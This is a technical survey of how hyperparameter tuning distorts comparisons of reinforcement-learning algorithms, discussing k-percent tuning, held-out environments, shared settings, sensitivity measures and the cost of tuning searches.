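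Mesbahi and colleagues respond that their goal is to encourage better agents and "not introduce a way to tune hyperparameters", so the procedure shouldn't be taken as a method for running a plant. They add that shorter runs save computation, and a search at k = 1 does use a hundredth of the steps of the same search over full lifetimes. The response is fair, but it means that good performance under k-percent tuning shows only that an agent can be set up from early data, not that doing so would be practical in the field. Hakhverdyan takes a stricter approach, in which the agent has to choose its own hyperparameters while interacting with the environment.

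### Were the searches equal?

The search differed between algorithms. In Catch, PT-DQN has two learning rates to choose, one for each network. Its grid had 448 combinations, compared with 960 for DQN, and each ran with 3 seeds instead of 10. The batch size and the buffer size stayed fixed.

The smaller number of seeds probably worked against PT-DQN. A setting that fails on one seed in five has about an even chance of getting through three tuning seeds without a failure, but only about an 11% chance with ten, so three seeds are much less likely to expose unreliable settings. PT-DQN did well anyway, which counts in its favour. However, DQN's candidate learning rates were a factor of ten apart, while PT-DQN's grid had extra values at 0.02 and 0.03, and two of the three selection rules picked 0.02. A finer learning-rate grid might have helped DQN too.

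In Jelly Bean World, the imbalance in the number of settings was reversed, with 48 combinations for DQN and 432 for PT-DQN. One of PT-DQN's extra hyperparameters is the time between resets of the transient network. The candidate values included 150,000 steps, which is also the interval at which the rewards change places, and may have been chosen by someone who knew the environment's schedule. A designer who had seen a fifth of the agent's life would have seen one change after 150,000 steps and might have guessed the interval, but one who had seen only 1% could not have. Limiting the tuning window doesn't stop designers from using what they already know to choose candidate values, so designer bias can remain under k-percent tuning.

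None of this accounts for the general pattern. In Catch, the mitigations other than PT-DQN were tuned over the same ranges as DQN for the hyperparameters they share with it, and most of them far outperformed it. Comparisons between individual mitigations are less reliable, especially where their grids differed in size.

The final runs used ten seeds, but their intervals leave out the uncertainty in the choice of setting, as in any two-stage procedure. Under k-percent tuning this may be the larger source of variation, because two settings that look equally good after 100,000 steps can perform very differently later. Resampling the tuning runs would show which other settings could easily have been chosen, and running those for a full lifetime would show how much better or worse the published choice was.

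### Is the test rigged against standard agents?

The collapse was arguably predictable, because the designer picks the setting that looks best after a short run, which favours fast early learning over good performance in a run a hundred times longer. Mesbahi cites earlier work in the thesis showing that hyperparameters don't carry over from one amount of data to another.

Mesbahi and colleagues grant that the failure may look obvious in such a strict test, but reply that several simple mitigations passed it. This is their best argument, and the results in Catch support it. If the test were impossible, or only rewarded fast starts, every algorithm would have failed. The interesting finding is therefore the gap between DQN and the mitigations, and DQN's collapse matters mainly as background.

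The choice of k is harder to defend. The 2024 paper recommends a window long enough for an agent to reach fairly good performance and meet some, but not all, of the changes in its environment. The experimenter needs to know how fast the agents learn and when the changes come to follow this advice. In research, the experimenter and the designer are usually the same person. She could also try several windows and publish the one in which her own algorithm does best, and the reversals in Jelly Bean World show that the choice can matter a great deal. Layer normalisation would have looked much better in a paper that tested it only at k = 1 than in one that tested it only at k = 20.

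Publishing results for a range of k values removes most of this freedom. Mesbahi and colleagues recommend exploring a range, although they admit that it takes a lot of computation at first. If the range goes up to 100%, the experimenter must tune over the full lifetime. The shorter windows then take little extra computation, because she can read their scores off the saved learning curves.

It is unclear whether the results extend to larger problems. All the experiments ran on a small cluster of ordinary processors. According to Mesbahi's thesis, researchers in continual reinforcement learning typically look for properties such as an environment more complex than the agent and rules or rewards that change over time. Catch has a board of 50 cells, and Cart-pole never changes. Jelly Bean World comes closest to the description, and there the mitigations gave some of their most mixed results,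 even though the designer could see a fifth of the agent's life.

Real deployments would be the most convincing evidence of whether tuning on 1% or 20% of an agent's life is more realistic, because they could show how much of that life designers typically see before they must commit to a hyperparameter setting. Behdin and colleagues, including Mesbahi, have since analysed successful real-world cases of agents that keep learning after deployment.

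## Is it enough to tune on some environments and judge on others?

With K-percent tuning, the designer tunes on only the early part of an agent's life, but she still tunes in the environment where she reports the result. She can instead tune on one group of environments and test the chosen setting on another. Or she can tune on every environment but use one setting for all of them, so that she can't fit the hyperparameters to each one.

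### Training games and test games

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues described environment overfitting in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011). A learning algorithm overfits an environment when it suits that environment so closely that it does badly in others its designer intended it for. Their extreme example is a Mountain Car agent that starts with the best policy and so beats every agent that learns, without learning anything itself. They thought reinforcement learning was more vulnerable to this than supervised learning, because a simulator gives the designer unlimited data for tuning, and she may have nothing left to learn about the environment by the time she tests the algorithm.

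A designer can specialise in helicopter controllers and ignore every other problem, but she overfits if her controller copes with the winds in her simulator and fails in other winds that real helicopters meet. Whiteson and colleagues therefore proposed drawing environments at random from a range that covers the intended use, tuning on some and testing on others. In an open version of this test, the designer knows the range and can draw as many tuning environments as she likes. In a secret version, she gets a small, fixed set, and a neutral third party runs the test. The secret version protects better against overfitting, but Whiteson and colleagues expected it to work mainly in competitions, since nobody can keep environments hidden for years.

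Whiteson and colleagues tried the open version on distorted variants of three classic tasks. The agents used tile coding, which divides the range of each sensor reading into cells and learns a value for each cell. One agent adjusted the range as new readings came in, another had a fixed range wide enough for every variant, and a third, the "cheater", received the correct range for each variant in advance. The researchers tried 3,024 settings of each agent on 25 tuning environments, then ran each agent's best setting on 100 new ones. The adaptive agent clearly beat the one with the wide range and roughly matched the cheater.

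Whiteson and colleagues point out that this advantage would vanish in a single environment once the designer had found the right range by trial and error, much like the hidden differences that Mesbahi and colleagues reported 14 years later. Whiteson and colleagues also admit that they chose the variants to favour the adaptive agent, so their experiment shows what the method can detect but gives little evidence of how often adaptation helps.

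The Atari benchmark began with a simpler split. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare and colleagues chose hyperparameters and refined their designs on five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They then tested on 50 other games, drawn at random from a list of 123.

Later researchers did not consistently keep to this split. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado and colleagues reported that some chose their hyperparameters using the entire suite and others tuned each game separately, and they recommended going back to the split. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly criticized the custom of testing trained agents in the environments where they had learned. Practice still looked mixed in 2021, when Hu and colleagues used both approaches in their QMIX experiments.

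### A shared setting in numbers

A small invented example shows how much the choice of safeguard can matter. Algorithm A has three settings, algorithm B has two, and their scores contain no random error.

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A, second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A, third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, first | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
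| B, second | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 |

If the designer tunes separately for each environment, she uses A's first setting in environment 1 and its second in environment 2, and A wins. If she uses one setting for both, A can't average more than 0.6. If she tunes in one environment and tests in the other, A does even worse, because the setting that looks perfect in one is the worst in the other.

| How the designer chooses | Score of A | Score of B |
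|---|---|---|
| Separately for each environment | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| One shared setting for both | 0.6 | 0.925 |
| Tuned in one, tested in the other | 0.2 | 0.90 |

All these scores are correct. An engineer with one environment and a fast simulator should choose A and search for its best setting, while an engineer who has to install controllers in a hundred buildings, without time to run a search in each, should choose B.

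The designer still saw both environments before she chose the shared setting, so B's 0.925 doesn't guarantee a good score in a third. Testing B in a held-out environment shows whether it scores well somewhere she didn't tune, but the result depends on which environments she happened to hold out.

### The cross-environment benchmark

Patterson and colleagues' 2024 benchmark requires each algorithm to use one hyperparameter setting across all environments. The experimenter first runs every setting a few times in every environment and converts the returns to a common scale. She then picks the setting with the highest average across environments and reruns it many more times in each one.

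The conversion is necessary because returns in Mountain Car are negative numbers in the hundreds and returns in Cart-pole are positive, so a plain average would mostly reflect whichever environment has the widest range. Reward scales are also arbitrary. As Whiteson and colleagues had noted, the penalty of −1 per step in Mountain Car could as well be −1,000. Patterson and colleagues replace each return x in environment E with the share of runs it beats:

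score(x, E) = (number of runs in E with a return below x) / (number of runs in E)

The count covers runs of every algorithm and setting in the experiment. A score of 0.25 means the agent did better than a quarter of those runs.

This puts every environment on a scale from 0 to 1, but it ignores the size of the gaps between returns. In a pool of ten runs, overtaking three more adds 0.3 to the score whether the return rises by 1 point or by 300. The score also depends on which other runs are in the pool. Adding a hundred very poor settings would make every decent agent look better, so scores from two papers aren't comparable unless both used the same pool.

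### Ten thousand simulated papers

To test the benchmark's reliability, Patterson and colleagues compared four algorithms in six small environments. DQN and DeepQ, a version of DQN that reacts more strongly to large errors, used neural networks, while QLearning and ESARSA used tile coding. Each neural-network agent had 48 hyperparameter settings, and each tile-coding agent had 72. The team ran every setting 250 times in every environment and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers and counted how many had the wrong ranking.

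With per-environment tuning, the errors were frequent:

| Environment | 3 runs per setting | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cart-pole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Thirty runs per setting is impractical for most deep reinforcement-learning papers, and even that many runs produced the wrong order on Acrobot more than a fifth of the time.

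The simulated papers with a shared setting used three runs per setting to choose it and 250 runs to evaluate the choice. All 10,000 got the overall order right, with ESARSA first, then QLearning, DeepQ and DQN. One reason is that each setting's average came from 18 runs, three in each of six environments. The comparison somewhat favors the benchmark, because one overall order is easier to get right than a separate order in each environment. Results for single environments remained unreliable. The whole procedure took about 1,760 hours of processor time, compared with 2,200 for per-environment tuning with ten runs.

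The DQN bias figures mentioned earlier, which were several times larger for per-environment tuning at ten or fewer seeds, come from the same runs. Patterson and colleagues used all 250 runs to find the truly best setting, picked a setting from a small sample as a researcher would, and subtracted its true performance from that of the best setting. They link this gap to overoptimistic results in the literature. Strictly, though, it measures how much performance a researcher loses by choosing the wrong setting, not the maximisation bias in the reported score.

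A small gap for the shared setting doesn't mean the agent performs well either, because the gap is measured from the best shared setting, which may be poor. Moving from per-environment tuning to a shared setting lowered scores substantially, by almost 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale in some simulated papers. The tile-coding agents lost more than the network agents, perhaps because they had more settings to fit to each environment.

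### What changed in the comparisons

In the example that Patterson and colleagues use to introduce the benchmark, the four algorithms ranked the same under both methods, but the methods differed in how badly an algorithm could fail. DeepQ looked dependable with per-environment tuning, but the best shared setting sacrificed its performance in Cliff World and Lunar Lander, where it did worse than random behaviour.

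DQN had a similar weakness. Most learning rates worked tolerably in Acrobot, Cart-pole and Mountain Car, so a researcher who used only those three might have concluded that DQN hardly needs tuning. DQN also tolerated a range of learning rates in Puddle World, but that range barely overlapped with the one that worked well in Cart-pole. A graph of one hyperparameter in one environment can therefore make an algorithm look easier to tune than it is.

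The team then used the benchmark to settle a disagreement about the noise that DDPG adds to its actions. Gaussian noise is drawn afresh at every step, while Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise drifts, so successive values are similar. Some researchers believed that the drifting kind led to better exploration. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 settings with each kind of noise on the 28 simulated-body tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, running each setting three times per task. The same setting performed best with both kinds, and they then ran it with each kind 30 times per task.

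The averages showed no meaningful difference. Drifting noise did better on 10 of the 28 tasks, but by a large margin on only one, in which a two-legged walker has to run. Patterson and colleagues consider the debate settled. That seems right for someone who wants one setting for the whole suite, but they concede that the gap on the running task may come from using a setting that compromises between tasks. Only tuning separately on that task would show whether drifting noise really suits it.

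### Tuning on a few environments and testing on all

Choosing a setting on a few environments and reporting results on the full suite, as the Atari split does, takes much less computation than tuning on every environment. Patterson and colleagues simulated this too, picking two of the six environments at random for tuning. The ranking of the algorithms varied widely between simulated papers, even with 100 runs per setting. With three runs per setting, the ranking was correct in only about 40% of the papers. Tuning on three environments was enough to separate DQN from DeepQ, but not QLearning from ESARSA, and adding a fourth didn't help with that pair.

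This test treats the order obtained by tuning on all six environments as correct. An experimenter who tunes on two and holds out four is asking a somewhat different question, because she is mostly measuring how the algorithms do where nobody has tuned them. Part of the variation between splits reflects real differences in that performance. For example, some choices of tuning environments leave DQN with a setting that fails on Lunar Lander. But she usually tries only one split, so she can't tell whether her result reflects the algorithms or her choice of two environments.

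Five tuning games out of 55 looks like a small sample by this standard. Settings may carry over better between Atari games than between six unrelated control tasks, because Atari games share a screen format and a joystick. Relying on that is risky, though, since the values chosen for Taïga's exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge hurt performance on several easier Atari games.

### New data for old settings

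The largest test of tuning on one task sequence and scoring on another comes from supervised learning. Cha and Cho studied classifiers that learn new image categories in sequence. For each algorithm, they drew 30 hyperparameter settings at random and trained with each one on five orderings of the categories. They then scored the algorithm by training it from scratch on a second sequence with the best setting.

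The table gives results for six of the algorithms on sequences of ten tasks, with 100 categories for tuning and 100 others for testing. Average accuracy is the mean over all ten stages, and final accuracy is the score after the last task.

| Algorithm | Average accuracy, tuning data | Average accuracy, new data | Final accuracy, tuning data | Final accuracy, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiC (2019) | 67.3% | 71.8% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
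| WA (2020) | 69.5% | 72.9% | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| PODNet (2020) | 68.7% | 71.8% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| DER (2021) | 72.9% | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.2% |
| FOSTER (2022) | 72.0% | 68.4% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| MEMO (2022) | 71.3% | 71.4% | 57.9% | 61.9% |

On the tuning data, FOSTER and MEMO beat the three oldest algorithms in both average and final accuracy. On the new data, they fell behind all three in average accuracy. Cha and Cho conclude that the newer algorithms are significantly inferior on unseen sequences, but FOSTER and MEMO still lead the older three in final accuracy. DER, which neither FOSTER nor MEMO beat on the tuning data, pulled further ahead of them by both measures. Most scores rose, presumably because the new categories were easier, so the algorithms' ranking is more informative here than their scores.

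Cha and Cho's results are more striking for algorithms that start from a network pretrained on a large image collection. They tuned these algorithms on bird photographs in one experiment and on artistic renditions of objects in another, and in both they tested on renditions of other objects. The next table shows how the choice of tuning data affected average accuracy.

| Algorithm | Tuned on birds | Tuned on renditions |
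|---|---|---|
| Ranpac | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| EASE | 69.4% | 83.8% |
| Adam-Adapter | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| CODA-Prompt | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| DualPrompt | 74.3% | 75.9% |
| L2P | 75.6% | 75.7% |

EASE, the newest of the six, comes second with settings tuned on similar data and last with settings tuned on birds. A researcher who held out her test data correctly could report either result. Ranpac hardly changed here, but it failed in other cases. In a 20-task sequence of unusually difficult photographs, with settings tuned on the renditions, its final accuracy averaged 38.5% with a standard deviation of 31 points, which means it collapsed on some orderings but not others.

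Even with held-out data, how algorithms rank depends partly on how closely the tuning data resemble the test data, so Cha and Cho sensibly recommend testing both close and distant cases. They kept the number of tasks and the number of categories per task the same for tuning and testing, because they thought a completely unpredictable test would be too harsh. They expect the same problem in continual reinforcement learning, but their experiments don't cover it.

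### When the length of the run is new as well

Every test so far in this section uses runs of about the same length in the new environment as in the old one. A hyperparameter setting could pass them all and still work well only for runs of that length.

In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025) had to choose settings for a much longer run. They built AgarCL, a test environment based on the online game Agar.io, in which a player's cell grows by absorbing food pellets and smaller cells. As the cell grows, it moves more slowly and the view zooms out, so the agent's success keeps changing the problem. The game never resets, even when a larger cell eats the agent.

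They ran DQN, PPO and SAC on the full game for 160 million frames but decided not to tune for that length. The full game has no natural end, and they argued that tuning for any particular horizon would tie the evaluation to it. Instead, they used each algorithm's settings from a much shorter mini-game, the one they considered most similar to the full game. The mini-game has scattered pellets but no opponents, viruses (which can split a large cell) or gradual loss of mass. They called this choice pragmatic and left open how to choose hyperparameters when there is no natural horizon.

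None of the three algorithms learned to play the full game effectively. This may be because the algorithms are inadequate or because the borrowed settings are wrong. Mohamed and colleagues note that good settings for 400,000 frames of Atari often differ from good settings for 200 million. The other mini-games help to separate the two explanations, because each algorithm had its own hyperparameter search there and every agent still failed in several of them, including following a path of pellets without resets and outgrowing a single opponent. The game is evidently too hard for these agents in ways that tuning doesn't fix, though better settings might have improved their scores in the full version.

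In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO agent to park a simulated car in four kinds of space that differed only in their angle. The agent trained on one kind after another, for 500,000 steps each. The researchers tuned the hyperparameters on perpendicular parking and kept them for the other three. The agent reached a 100% success rate in the perpendicular space and both diagonal ones, but never learned to park parallel to the kerb.

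The agent learned parallel parking only after Nolle and colleagues changed both the hyperparameters and the reward function. They had first tried each change alone, and neither worked. The new hyperparameters included a different learning rate, larger batches, more stored experience and longer training. This was a small experiment with five runs, and the need for longer training may mean only that parallel parking is harder. But the result does show how poorly a designer's sense of which tasks are similar can predict where a setting will work, since the team had expected one agent to learn all four tasks easily.

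### What one published setting proves

Some agents come with a single setting that their designers recommend for everything. The best-known example is DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023. It learns a model of its environment and improves its policy using experience generated by that model. Its designers reported strong results with one setting on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, control of simulated bodies, and Minecraft.

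An agent like algorithm A in the invented example couldn't do this, so the achievement is real even if the designers watched all 150 tasks while they developed the agent. They had to make one choice for all the tasks, whereas per-environment tuning would have allowed them 150. Luck can't have helped much either. In the earlier example with 100 equally good settings, picking by the average over 150 such environments would shrink the inflation from 29 points to about 2.

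The fit to the test suite is harder to rule out, because designers choose much more than numerical settings. If an agent fails on one group of tasks, they may change how it scales rewards or add a normalisation layer, and keep the change if the suite's average improves. Each change applies to every task, but together the changes can adapt the agent to the kinds of task in the suite. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own benchmark. A team that repeatedly tunes its algorithm under the shared-setting rule still gains an advantage over its baselines, and laboratories with more computing power can do this for longer.

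If an agent was developed on its test suite, a good result shows that one hyperparameter setting can work across all those tasks, and that the setting is a sensible starting point for a user with a similar task. It doesn't show how the agent would do on an unfamiliar kind of task, or that the agent is better than a baseline whose designers had no chance to adapt it to the same suite. A fairer comparison would tune the baseline on those tasks with comparable effort and use one setting for all of them.

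However, environments built after an agent is published can serve as a test set, because the designers couldn't have adapted the released code or hyperparameters to them. If other researchers run the agent there unchanged, and publish the failures along with the successes, they get the kind of evidence that Whiteson and colleagues wanted from a neutral third party, without anyone having to keep the test environments secret.

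## How should the cost of tuning be counted and reported?

The safeguards described so far limit what a designer can tune on, but not how many settings she tries or how many steps she uses. Two agents may score equally well on fresh seeds and in new environments even though one took a single run to set up and the other took 960. Anyone choosing between them for a water treatment plant would want to know how many runs each one needed.

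The problem has grown as algorithms have gained more hyperparameters. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 3 in Q-learning (from 1989), 16 in DQN, 25 in Rainbow and 41 in DreamerV3, excluding the size and shape of the networks.

### Measuring dependence on tuning

Adkins and colleagues measure how much an algorithm gains from per-environment tuning. They first put the scores from all environments on a common scale. Let p(e, h) be the average return of setting h in environment e over the whole run, and let p5(e) and p95(e) be the 5th and 95th percentiles of the performance observed in that environment. The normalised score is

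Γ(e, h) = (p(e, h) − p5(e)) / (p95(e) − p5(e))

The algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity is the difference between two averages of these scores:

sensitivity = mean over e of [max over h of Γ(e, h)] − max over h of [mean over e of Γ(e, h)]

An algorithm's sensitivity is its average score with the best setting for each environment, minus its average score with the best shared setting. In the last section's invented example, algorithm A scored 1.0 with per-environment tuning and 0.6 with a shared setting, so its sensitivity is 0.4, compared with 0.025 for algorithm B.

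A low sensitivity isn't enough to recommend an algorithm, because one that fails in every environment with every setting has a sensitivity of zero. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against the per-environment score. They use this plot to compare plain PPO with six versions that each add one kind of normalisation, which many researchers believe makes PPO easier to tune.

Three of the versions rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. One standardises the advantage within each small batch of data. The other two come from work on DreamerV3 and divide the advantage by the gap between high and low returns, in one case with a lower limit on the divisor. A fourth version compresses the value network's targets with the symlog function, which shrinks large numbers much more than small ones. The last two standardise or compress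 the agent's observations.

The team tried five values for each of four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and value networks, the bonus for random behaviour, and λ, the weight given to rewards actually received. They ran each of the 625 resulting settings 200 times for 3 million steps on five simulated bodies from Brax. The experiments took more than 4.3 million runs in total. The last column of the table follows from the definition, since the shared-setting score is the per-environment score minus the sensitivity.

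| Change to PPO | Per-environment score | Sensitivity | Best shared-setting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage standardised in each batch | Higher | Higher, by less | Higher |
| Advantage divided by range of returns | Higher | Higher, by more | Lower |
| Same, with a lower limit on the divisor | Higher | Higher, by more | Lower |
| Value targets compressed | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher | Lower |
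| Observations standardised or compressed | Little change | Perhaps slightly lower | Unclear |

None of the changes both raised the per-environment score and lowered sensitivity. Dividing the advantage by the range of returns appears to help with separate tuning for each body, but plain PPO apparently does better when one setting must work for all five. This doesn't contradict DreamerV3's success with a single setting. The five bodies are fairly similar, and Adkins and colleagues note that rewards may vary too little in size across them to show the benefit of compressing value targets. The rewards may also vary too little to show the benefit of rescaling the advantage.

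Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter retuned for each environment and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters a designer must tune for each environment, with the rest left at their best shared setting, to reach 95% of the score she would get by tuning all of them for each environment.

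Some versions of PPO nearly reached their best score with three hyperparameters tuned, while others kept improving with each additional one. The two versions that divide the advantage by the range of returns were similarly sensitive, but the one with a lower bound did better when only a few hyperparameters were tuned. For plain PPO, λ was the most useful hyperparameter to tune.

Both measures depend on the choice of environments. Adkins and colleagues point out that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments where every setting does well, although normalisation would partly counteract this. When they left out one of the five bodies at a time, the versions mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO.

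Using too few seeds also inflates sensitivity, because picking the best setting separately in each environment favors lucky scores more than picking one setting for all of them. In the earlier invented example of 100 equally good settings with three seeds each, extended to five such environments, per-environment tuning would inflate the average score by 29 points and tuning a shared setting would inflate it by only 13. The algorithm would therefore seem to have a sensitivity of 16 points when its true sensitivity is zero. With 625 settings and 200 seeds, as in the PPO study, the error would be between 2 and 3 points.

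A more basic limitation is that sensitivity does not measure how hard the best shared setting is to find. If one setting in 625 works perfectly everywhere and the others fail, the algorithm's sensitivity is zero. Such an algorithm suits a user who can copy the setting from a paper, but not one whose environment needs a new search.

### Charging for the search

In *Ignoring Hyperparameter Tuning Costs Misleads the Development of Efficient RL Algorithms*, Tang and Zhang (2025) count the experience that each algorithm's hyperparameter search would use toward that algorithm's total. They start from a difference between supervised and reinforcement learning.

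Suppose a researcher has 10,000 labelled examples and wants to compare 81 settings of a classifier. She can train all 81 models on the same 5,000 examples and compare them on the other 5,000. Trying more settings takes more computing but hardly any more data. It raises the risk that a poor model will look good by luck, but the data needed to guard against this grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, which doubles between 9 settings and 81.

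Online agents have no fixed dataset to share, so 81 agents with different settings need 81 separate streams of experience. The obvious way to divide T episodes among M settings is to give each setting T/M episodes and keep the best resulting policy. Tang and Zhang show that this policy performs close to what the best setting would achieve with T/M episodes, which gives an upper bound on how far it falls short of the best possible policy.

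They also prove a lower bound: no search method that treats the algorithm as a black box can guarantee, with a probability above one half, to match what the best setting would achieve with 2T/M episodes. The factor of two makes sense because fewer than half of the settings can receive more than 2T/M episodes each, and there is no way to know in advance which ones should. An equal split gives each setting T/M episodes, so it is within a factor of about two of the best possible guarantee. With three values per hyperparameter, M is 3 to the power of the number of hyperparameters, so the number of episodes needed for the same guarantee grows exponentially as designers add more.

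From these bounds, Tang and Zhang derive a measure called effective sample complexity:

effective sample complexity = number of settings × episodes the best setting needs to reach a target

In the following constructed example, a complex algorithm learns twice as fast as a simple one after tuning.

| Algorithm | Values tried per hyperparameter | Settings | Episodes needed with best setting | Effective sample complexity |
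|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 2 hyperparameters | 3 | 9 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Complex, 4 hyperparameters | 3 | 81 | 50,000 | 4,050,000 |
| Complex, 4 hyperparameters | 2 | 16 | 50,000 | 800,000 |

With three values per hyperparameter, the complex algorithm requires four and a half times as much tuning as the simple one. With two values, it requires less tuning than the simple one, provided that the smaller grid still contains an equally good setting. The algorithm is the same in the last two rows, so the result depends heavily on how fine a grid the analyst chooses.

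A companion measure, effective area under the curve, counts the reward collected during learning. It adds up the best setting's rewards over the first T/M episodes and multiplies the sum by M. If the total budget were 3 million steps, the measure would use only about the first 37,000 steps of an algorithm with 81 settings. This penalises large searches as intended, but it also favours algorithms that learn quickly at the start, much as short tuning windows do.

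Tang and Zhang applied both measures to four algorithms on five simulated bodies from the MuJoCo benchmark, with ten runs of 3 million steps per setting. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) scores actions by comparing returns within a group, so it needs no value network. Vanilla PPO subtracts the value network's estimate from the return. PPO+GAE uses generalised advantage estimation, which blends actual rewards with estimated values in a proportion set by λ. PPO+ADVN also standardises the advantage in each batch.

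| Algorithm | Hyperparameters varied | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 9 |
| Vanilla PPO | 3 | 27 |
| PPO+GAE | 4 | 81 |
| PPO+ADVN | 4 | 81 |

The ranking of algorithms included only the first three. PPO+GAE came first, vanilla PPO second and GRPO last when they were compared in the usual way, by their best settings alone. When the search over settings was also counted, vanilla PPO came first on both measures. GRPO had the smallest search but still came last, because it never reached the target in two environments. The target was the 90th percentile of returns over all algorithms and settings.

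Vanilla PPO is essentially PPO+GAE with λ fixed at 1, because at that value generalised advantage estimation reduces to the return minus the estimated value. A designer could equally fix λ at 0.9 and search 27 settings of PPO+GAE. Vanilla PPO's win therefore shows that tuning λ for each environment wasn't worth tripling the search, but it doesn't show that generalised advantage estimation is inefficient.

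Another experiment by Tang and Zhang supports this reading. They let between zero and four hyperparameters of PPO+GAE and PPO+ADVN vary between environments and fixed the rest at shared values. Both measures generally got worse as more hyperparameters could vary. When only one could vary, the best choice was λ, as it was for plain PPO in Adkins and colleagues' study. However, the fixed values came from a search over the same five environments, and Tang and Zhang did not count that search as tuning. The results therefore apply to someone who already knows good values from similar tasks.

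The lower bound is also weaker in practice because it assumes that the designer can learn nothing from a setting's early performance. Suppose she runs all 81 settings from the example for 5,000 episodes, keeps the best 9, and runs those up to 50,000. The search then takes 810,000 episodes, a fifth of the total in the table. The theorem rules out any guarantee that this shortcut finds the best setting, since a setting that starts slowly might have finished first, and the collapses after k-percent tuning show that early results can mislead. But where early results predict later ones, multiplying by the full number of settings greatly overstates the number of episodes needed. The formula can also understate that number, because it allows only one run per setting, and a designer usually needs several seeds to tell good settings apart.

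### Leaving the user nothing to tune

*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) proposes evaluating only complete algorithms. An algorithm is complete if a user can run it in an environment knowing only basic facts, such as the number of possible actions. It may fix its hyperparameters in advance, adapt them as it learns, or draw them at random, but the user does not choose them.

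They illustrate the need for this with an extreme case, an algorithm that treats every number in its policy as a hyperparameter. Once a search has found the best policy, the "algorithm" is optimal from its first step, although it has learned nothing. Ordinary tuning does the same on a smaller scale when it selects the amount of exploration a task needs.

Jordan and colleagues wanted to test algorithms that had no complete definition, so they completed each one by drawing new hyperparameters at random from fixed ranges for every run. The average over many runs shows how well an algorithm is likely to do for someone who doesn't know how to tune it. They tested 11 algorithms in 15 small environments, with 10,000 runs for each combination.

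Nearly all the differences came from how often an algorithm failed. With a good setting, every algorithm performed close to the optimum, so a standard comparison of tuned agents would have shown little difference between them. This is further evidence that such comparisons can hide differences, and it comes from a different team than Mesbahi and colleagues, using much simpler agents. The two leading algorithms used Parl2, which adapts the learning rate automatically and rarely let learning diverge. They scored 0.46 and 0.44 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, and the next algorithm scored 0.16. PPO came last with 0.05, though its score was not statistically distinguishable from that of any other algorithm outside the top two.

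PPO's low score partly reflects the ranges. Suppose an algorithm works only when its learning rate falls within one tenfold range. If the analyst draws rates evenly across five such ranges, including the one that works, a fifth of the runs will succeed. If she narrows the five to two and keeps the one that works, half will. The person who writes the definition can therefore still favour an algorithm she knows well. Jordan and colleagues would answer that this knowledge is now part of the published algorithm, where anyone can use it. That is better than leaving it with the inventor, but it doesn't make the comparison fair to a baseline whose ranges someone else chose. Adkins and colleagues also object that random draws don't reflect how people tune their agents.

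Even without hyperparameter tuning, a reliable comparison can take many runs. In *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) studied eight algorithms with no hyperparameters left to set, in 14 classic environments. They drew small samples from about 334,000 runs of each algorithm in each environment and checked how often the resulting confidence intervals were wrong. When they weighted every environment equally, they needed at least 100 seeds per combination for reliable intervals, whereas highly cited papers often use one to five. They concluded that researchers should rely less on rankings and do more controlled experiments on why an algorithm works.

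### Searching within one lifetime

Hakhverdyan's thesis makes the hyperparameter search part of the agent, so reward lost to bad settings appears on the learning curve and tuning doesn't have to be counted separately. Hakhverdyan gave SAC and PPO a total of 3 million steps on each of five simulated bodies. In the basic version, the agent tries a setting for 200,000 steps, then starts again from scratch with another. A Bayesian optimiser picks each new setting by using the scores so far to predict which ones look promising. After 1 or 2 million steps, the agent uses the best setting it has found for the rest of the run.

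The budget allows only five or ten settings, so the number of hyperparameters matters a lot. When the optimiser tuned only the learning rate, with the other values at their defaults, PPO performed about as well as SAC. When it tuned seven hyperparameters for PPO and five for SAC, PPO fell well behind. For SAC, tuning five hyperparameters instead of one helped on HalfCheetah but hurt on Walker2D. A conventional search in a separate phase would probably have hidden much of PPO's disadvantage.

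Restarting from scratch wastes what the agent has learned and may not be possible in a real plant. In a second version, the agent therefore keeps its network weights and stored experience when it changes settings. If performance drops by more than a tenth, it restores the weights and experience it had before the change. Without this rule, SAC on HalfCheetah collapsed after about 500,000 steps and didn't recover. With it, SAC did about as well over 3 million steps as the versions that restarted, but PPO didn't benefit.

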